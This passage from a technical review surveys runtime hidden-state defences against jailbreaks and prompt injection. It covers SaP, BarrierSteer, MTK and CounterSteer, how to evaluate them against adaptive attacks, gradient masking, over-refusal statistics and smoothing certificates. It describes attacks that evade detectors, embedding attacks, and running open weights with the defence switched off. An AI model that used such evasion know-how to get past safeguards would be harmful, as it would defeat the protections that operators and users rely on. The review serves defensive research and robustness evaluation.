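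Attacks designed with knowledge of MTK both succeeded and escaped detection at most 19% of the time. Similar attacks on four earlier detectors, including SaP's polytope (used here only to detect attacks, not to correct states), did so 74% of the time on average. MTK relies on sorting, which has no useful gradient, so gradient masking may account for part of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might defeat the method by keeping a prompt's states close to harmless ones at every layer.

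#### How many false alarms are acceptable?

A false-alarm rate of 5% is common in research but far too high for most products. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, including 100 jailbreaks. A detector that catches every jailbreak but flags 5% of the other requests would also stop about 5,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's classifiers, by comparison, flagged about 0.05% of real traffic.

These detectors miss more jailbreaks when their thresholds are set to allow fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, MTK caught 74% of GCG jailbreaks, and at 0.1% it caught 19%. In the example above, the 0.1% setting would stop about 100 harmless requests and let 81 of the 100 jailbreaks through. Zhang and colleagues found that the other detectors they tested at this setting did even worse.

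RTV and MTK can trigger a refusal, but they don't replace a defence that corrects states, because they don't supply a safer hidden state from which the model could continue. SaP and BarrierSteer do supply one, but only at layer 20 in the published tests. Correcting states along a whole path through the layers would require specifying what a safe path looks like, which is harder than recognising an unusual one.

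### Thresholds set in English

A defence can also fail because its settings don't suit the input. Lu and colleagues set the threshold for activation capping using responses in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) checked whether this threshold would suit 30 other languages in Qwen 3 32B, one of the models Lu and colleagues had capped.

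They translated 50 questions into each language and recorded the model's average hidden state when it answered without being told to play a role. They then measured how far this state extended along the English Assistant Axis in layers 46 to 53, where Lu and colleagues apply the cap, and subtracted the English threshold. A positive result means the cap would not change the average state.

English was the only language in which the average state was above the threshold. In the other 30, the cap would push the average state towards the Assistant end even in ordinary conversation. The shortfall tended to be largest in languages with the least text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its position on the axis was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.3 70B, the other model that Lu and colleagues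 capped.

It isn't clear how much harm this would do, because Yoo and colleagues measured where the states lie but did not run the cap in other languages. A constant push could distort harmless answers, but it could also be useful, since earlier research found that models comply with harmful requests more often in languages with little training data. All the translations were also done by machine, and no native speakers checked them, so some of the differences may reflect poor translations.

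The direction of the axis also varies by language. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate Assistant Axis for each language, and its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.97.

The English direction seems usable in other languages, and the threshold is probably the bigger problem. In a test of plain steering on role-play jailbreaks in nine languages, a strong push towards the Assistant reduced clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%. Each language's own axis worked slightly better than the English one, but the difference was statistically significant only for a weak push, at 1.8 percentage points.

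Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language. The software would then have to identify the language of each conversation and handle conversations that mix languages.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

Even a defence that stops attacks can make a model worse at ordinary work. How much worse BarrierSteer makes it depends mostly on the defence's strength, $\alpha$, and on the model. The table gives Tran and colleagues' average results for two models, in per cent. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

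| Model | $\alpha$ | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | No defence | 28 | 56 | 25 |
| | 0.001 | 28 | 56 | 13 |
| | 0.01 | 29 | 56 | 13 |
| | 0.1 | 60 | 50 | 12 |
| | 1.0 | 77 | 38 | 7 |
| Ministral-8B | No defence | 20 | 65 | 64 |
| | 0.1 | 21 | 63 | 63 |
| | 0.2 | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| | 1.0 | 58 | 44 | 6 |

The defence harmed Ministral only slightly at $\alpha = 0.1$ but severely at 0.2. Doubling $\alpha$ more than tripled over-refusal and removed most of the model's ability to solve school-level word problems. Results at 0.2 also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 24 points for over-refusal, so one set of barriers can do much more damage than another. A developer who raised $\alpha$ slightly to stop more attacks could easily damage the model badly.

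The drop in Qwen2's GSM8K score is harder to explain. Tran and colleagues reported a fall from 25% to 13% at the weakest setting, while MMLU and over-refusal hardly changed, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the loss.

BarrierSteer itself may not have caused the drop. Three other edits left Qwen2 with scores between 12% and 13%: SaP, adding a fixed direction to every state, and deleting one from every state. Four such different edits are unlikely to do the same amount of damage by coincidence, so part of the cause may be something they share, such as how the test software handled edited states. However, a fifth edit at the same layer, learned by training, left the score at 23%, which counts against this explanation. None of the other three models lost more than two points on GSM8K under BarrierSteer in the main comparison.

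On Llama 2, BarrierSteer raised over-refusal by less than two points in the main comparison and did not lower MMLU or GSM8K scores. On Gemma-2-9B, it changed scores on each of six ability tests by less than one point, but raised over-refusal from 28% to 32%, the largest rise among the four models. Gemma was also the model it protected least against adaptive attacks. Deleting a direction from every state protected Gemma better against these attacks, but lowered its GSM8K score from 74% to 50% and raised over-refusal to 43%.

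Developers can choose a weaker setting for ordinary use and a stronger one where safety matters more. Tran and colleagues also suggest varying the strength automatically, according to the task and how uncertain the barriers are, but they have not tested this.

### Incoherent text

Chen and colleagues observed that SaP can make models, Ministral-8B in particular, write incoherent text under many attacks. Attack success rates can hide this problem because incoherent text counts as a successful defence under HarmBench's classifier, which checks only for harmful behaviour.

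SaP's low attack success rate on Ministral may therefore mean that the correction led the model to a safe answer, or that it broke the model's ability to answer at all. Either way, the attacker doesn't get a harmful answer. But if the polytope wrongly flags a harmless request, a user who gets nonsense instead of a refusal won't know what happened.

Chen and colleagues report that Ministral performed normally on standard tests with SaP, scoring 63.3% on MMLU compared with 63.4% without it. Another of their results suggests that ordinary questions still trigger corrections fairly often. When they used the same polytope to reject requests instead of correcting states, Ministral's MMLU score fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the polytope must have flagged a large share of ordinary exam questions.

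The corrections evidently didn't change which of the four answer letters the model chose, but they could still damage a long answer. Tran and colleagues found a normal GSM8K score for Ministral with SaP, but they had trained a different polytope, so their result doesn't establish how the original version behaves.

### Running the model without the defence

A runtime defence leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the defence, whatever region, layer or threshold it uses.

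These defences can protect a service whose operator controls the computers, but not a model that anyone can download. Safety training, unlike these defences, is part of the weights that people download, but they can remove it too. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, tested SafeNudge on a version of Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed.

The published tests of SaP and BarrierSteer all used models with downloadable weights, because researchers need access to hidden states. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer is not yet ready for production, and that showing it is ready would require access to the hidden states of the most advanced models. The companies that run those models as closed services are best placed to enforce such a defence, and for now only they can test it on those models.

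## What evidence would show that such a defence is robust?

A defence is robust if no attack within stated limits can beat it, but testers can show only that the attacks they tried failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately. The paper focuses mainly on image classifiers, but most of its principles apply to any defence.

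### What the tester should attack

A claim of robustness must specify what counts as harm, what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without these limits, either no experiment could refute the claim or almost any could. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The developer may keep a small secret, such as random numbers generated for each request, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

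The attack also has to run against the complete system, with every detector, threshold and correction switched on. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, describe a design that failed because it protected only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. A constraint that corrects only the hidden states outside its safe region could fail in the same way, and testing the correction alone would not reveal the problem.

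One defence adds safety instructions to every prompt and has the model review its own answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, prompts from a fixed benchmark succeeded against it 9.7% of the time, while an attacker with ten attempts per request succeeded 45.0% of the time. Much of the rise came from repeated attempts, since an attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of a sample of 100 requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed benchmark ranked two defences in the wrong order.

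Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between published scores and adaptive attacks in most of the twelve defences they tested.

Showing that a defence is robust takes more than one kind of attack, because different attacks can lead to opposite conclusions. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training reduced the success rate of PAIR, which uses no gradients, from 98% to 75%, but raised that of the gradient-based attack GCG from 36% to 67%.

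Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a defence as having failed on a request if any attack succeeds on that request. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30% of requests, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%.

The search also has to run for long enough. Doubling the number of steps and seeing whether more attacks succeed is a simple check. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware could beat it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues focus more on how much computation an attack needs, and plot attack success against computation. GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR to reach 50% success on Qwen2.5-7B. Such a plot is useful for both approaches because it shows how much computation an attack needs and whether its success rate was still rising when the test stopped.

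Finally, the test should use requests that were not used to train the defence, and preferably unfamiliar attack methods too. SaP did much worse against static attacks when Tran and colleagues kept the test requests out of its training data. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can also overfit to the attack method used in training, however strong that method is.

### What to report beside the success rate

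Since refusals and nonsense both lower the attack success rate, a useful report counts harmful answers, refusals, incoherent text and sensible safe answers separately. It also gives the rate at which the defended model refuses harmless requests and its scores on capability tests, including some that need long answers.

Bayoumi and colleagues report that their layered defence raised over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. They also used one model to review answers within the defence and a different one to score attacks. If one classifier did both jobs, any harmful answer it failed to recognise would reach the user and still count as a success for the defence.

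### Warning signs of gradient masking

Carlini and colleagues expand a list of warning signs by Athalye and colleagues. Both lists rely on comparisons between two attackers, one of whom has every advantage the other has and so should do at least as well. If the better-equipped attacker does worse, their search for an attack is probably flawed. The last column below is an assessment of how far each sign applies to language models.

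| Warning sign for images | Does it carry over to text? |
|---|---|
| Gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones | Weakly, because gradient-based attacks on text are often worse anyway |
| Attacks prepared on a similar model beat attacks on the defended model | Yes, if both use the same kind of search |
| Random search finds failures that gradients miss | Partly; random tokens rarely work, but repeated rewording is a rough equivalent |
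| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | Only loosely; it is more useful to check that the attacker's score improves during the search |
| Larger permitted changes don't raise success | Partly; text has no agreed measure of size, but a longer suffix should not make an attack weaker |
| Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success | No |

The last sign works for images because an attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A jailbreak, however, has to make the model give a harmful answer, and there may be no prompt that does so.

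Of these signs, readers are most likely to misapply the first. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates on nine models that had no runtime defence to mask gradients. GCG did not beat either of the others on any model. They ran it for only ten steps, compared with 500 in the original method, so a longer search might have done better.

For text, it is therefore more informative to measure how the gap between gradient-based and gradient-free attack success changes when the defence is switched on. Suppose the defence reduces gradient-based success from 40% to 0%, but gradient-free success only from 90% to 85%. It is then reasonable to suspect gradient masking, although the gradient-based search could have failed for another reason.

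Running the same attack on the undefended model is a useful control. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is weak evidence of robustness. Even so, Carlini and colleagues call their checklist for evaluating defences neither necessary nor sufficient, and think that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item.

### What tests on continuous embeddings can show

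A tester can avoid the problem of discrete tokens by changing their embeddings directly. Embeddings are continuous, so gradient methods work on them much as they do on pixels.

Every text prompt corresponds to a list of embeddings, so an attacker who controls the embeddings can do everything a text attacker can with a prompt of the same length. They can also use lists that correspond to no text, as most do. If a text attack succeeds where the embedding attack fails, the embedding search has missed a solution. This makes the comparison, which was unreliable for GCG, a fair test again.

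A successful embedding attack shows that some input gets harmful output past the defence, but there may be no text that produces that input. The attack's success rate is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a service that accepts only text. People who can feed embeddings into a model usually run it themselves, and could switch a runtime defence off.

A failed embedding attack is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed text attack, but only if the search was good. Derya and Sunar point to Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains a model to divert harmful internal states. Its original evaluation included an embedding attack. Schwinn and Geisler later made three changes to that attack and succeeded 100% of the time on both released models.

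### CounterSteer and a zero that proves little

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) applies many of these standards to a hidden-state defence. The defence protects agents, which are models that use tools, against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the user is innocent, but the defence works much like plain steering.

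At a few layers, CounterSteer subtracts a fixed direction $d$ from the hidden state of every token in a tool's output, then restores the state's original length:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{h - c\,d}{\lVert h - c\,d \rVert}$$

The strength $c$ is constant at each layer. The formula has no threshold or inner search, so its derivative is accurate almost everywhere, and the edit is unlikely to mask gradients by itself.

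Russinovich treated the direction as public and gave a GCG attacker the exact direction and strength used on gpt-oss-20b. Secrecy would have added little protection, because rerunning the published recipe with the same examples produced a direction whose cosine similarity with the real one was about 0.975.

The attacker could have either of two goals. In a tool hijack, the agent calls a tool that the attacker chose. GCG achieved this in 2 of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 13%. In parameter manipulation, the agent calls the right tool but with a detail that the attacker supplied, such as a different recipient. For this goal, Russinovich attributes none of 52 possible compromises to the gradients. Two versions of the test each recorded one compromise, but one also occurred without GCG's suffix, and the other was a scoring error because the model had only quoted the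 injected text.

A gradient-free search did much better at parameter manipulation. It tried 24 wordings on each of 18 examples and succeeded at least once on 13 of them, compared with all 18 when the defence was off. (These figures count any answer that followed the injected instruction. If success requires the attacker's exact text, they fall to 1 and 3.)

Success rates of 0 of 52 with gradients and 13 of 18 without them would strongly suggest gradient masking in a test on an image model. Russinovich found that the gradient attack may instead have been aimed at the wrong point in the agent's output. It tried to make the agent produce the manipulated call before any reasoning, but none of the 306 observed compromises had occurred there, because the agent always reasoned first. A second version aimed at a more realistic point, but its search stalled in most cases.

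The control on the undefended model supports the same conclusion. Plain injections succeeded in 38 of 52 cases, and adding GCG's suffixes reduced this to 28. In the second version the figures were 34 and 29. An attack that makes injections less effective even without a defence is a poor test of the defence. Russinovich therefore declines to describe the zero result as white-box robustness, which seems right.

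Russinovich replayed 2,052 attacks from a public contest, all of which had succeeded against other models, and none got past CounterSteer. But only 128 of them worked on the undefended model, so only those 128 tested the defence.

The length limit on answers also affected the scores. With a limit of 768 tokens per turn, 36% of attacks on the undefended agent succeeded, and with 4,096 tokens, 47% of the same attacks did. The shorter limit had cut some agents off before they carried out the injected instruction, and the scoring software counted those cases as safe.

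CounterSteer could score well just by stopping the agent from acting, so Russinovich rejected settings that made the agent fail to act more often than it did without an attack. A separate test put exam questions inside the tool output that CounterSteer edits. The MMLU score fell from 81% to 70%, while GSM8K stayed at 91%, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task.

Russinovich kept the existing version of the defence after testing on held-out data, although a rival version had done better in development. The rival had cut the rate of parameter manipulation on web pages from 12.6% to 6.3% during development. In a single run on new data, however, it allowed four compromises in 24 cases, while the existing version allowed one, though these numbers are small.

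### What smoothing certificates cover

A certificate covers every attack of a stated kind, so it avoids the problem of badly aimed attacks. Two certificates for language models use smoothing, in which the system makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and takes a vote.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and changes a share of the characters in each, chosen at random. It takes a majority vote on whether the copies led to a jailbreak, then returns an answer that agrees with the vote. Its certificate covers prompts that consist of a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix. The original version of the certificate assumes that the suffix always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed.

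Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and found that attack success declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. They assume only that the suffix fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. The chance $\alpha$ that a single copy resists the attack then satisfies

$$\alpha \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\,\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters change})$$

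With $N$ copies, the defence succeeds if at least half of them resist, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $N$ is 10, for example, the defence succeeds about 99.4% of the time.

The mathematics is sound, but $k$ and $\varepsilon$ come from measured attacks. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate that changing six characters reduces the success rate to below 5%. They assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the altered copies, and attacks they didn't measure may be less fragile.

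Another weakness of the measurement is that the fitted curve averages over many suffixes, while the assumption applies to each one. If one suffix in 20 survives every change and the other 19 always fail, the average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who finds the surviving suffix wins every vote.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, give a proof that assumes nothing about how fragile attacks are. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, makes several copies of the prompt and hides random tokens of the user's text in each, leaving the surrounding template intact. A vote across the copies decides whether the model refuses. They also retrain the model to cope with missing words, so this is not purely a runtime defence, although the proof holds for any model.

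The proof compares two prompts of the same length that differ in $r$ of their $n$ user tokens. If each copy shows $m$ of those tokens, the chance that it shows none of the changed ones is

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

In that case, the model receives the same text for both prompts and must vote the same way. The changed tokens can therefore affect at most a share $1 - \rho$ of the votes. Switching that whole share from one side to the other changes the margin by $2(1 - \rho)$, so the result cannot change if the original margin is larger than that.

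Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem states a weaker one, $1 - 2\rho$. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG when each copy shows 70% of the user's text. With one changed token, $\rho$ is then 0.3, and the proof requires a margin above 1.4. A margin can't exceed 1, so the proof can't certify any changed tokens at that setting. Even the weaker condition would certify at most seven changed tokens with the 100,000 copies they used.

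Showing less of the text makes the certificate possible. If each copy shows 10 of 100 tokens and the vote is nearly unanimous, the proof can cover up to six substitutions. But the model scored 34% on MMLU with 10% of the text visible, compared with 68% with 70% visible.

The certificate also covers only substitutions. It does not cover an added suffix, because that makes the prompt longer, or a role-play prompt, because that may change almost every word.

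Both certificates concern changes to a prompt and the vote that follows. Neither proof involves hidden states, so neither certificate covers a safe region of them. Cheng and colleagues' proof would hold equally well for a model with a badly drawn safe region or none.

Certifying a safe region requires proving that the defence always keeps the state inside it, and that every state in the region leads to harmless text once the remaining layers have run and all later tokens have been generated. BarrierSteer's theorem addresses part of the first requirement, under assumptions about how states move, but not the second.
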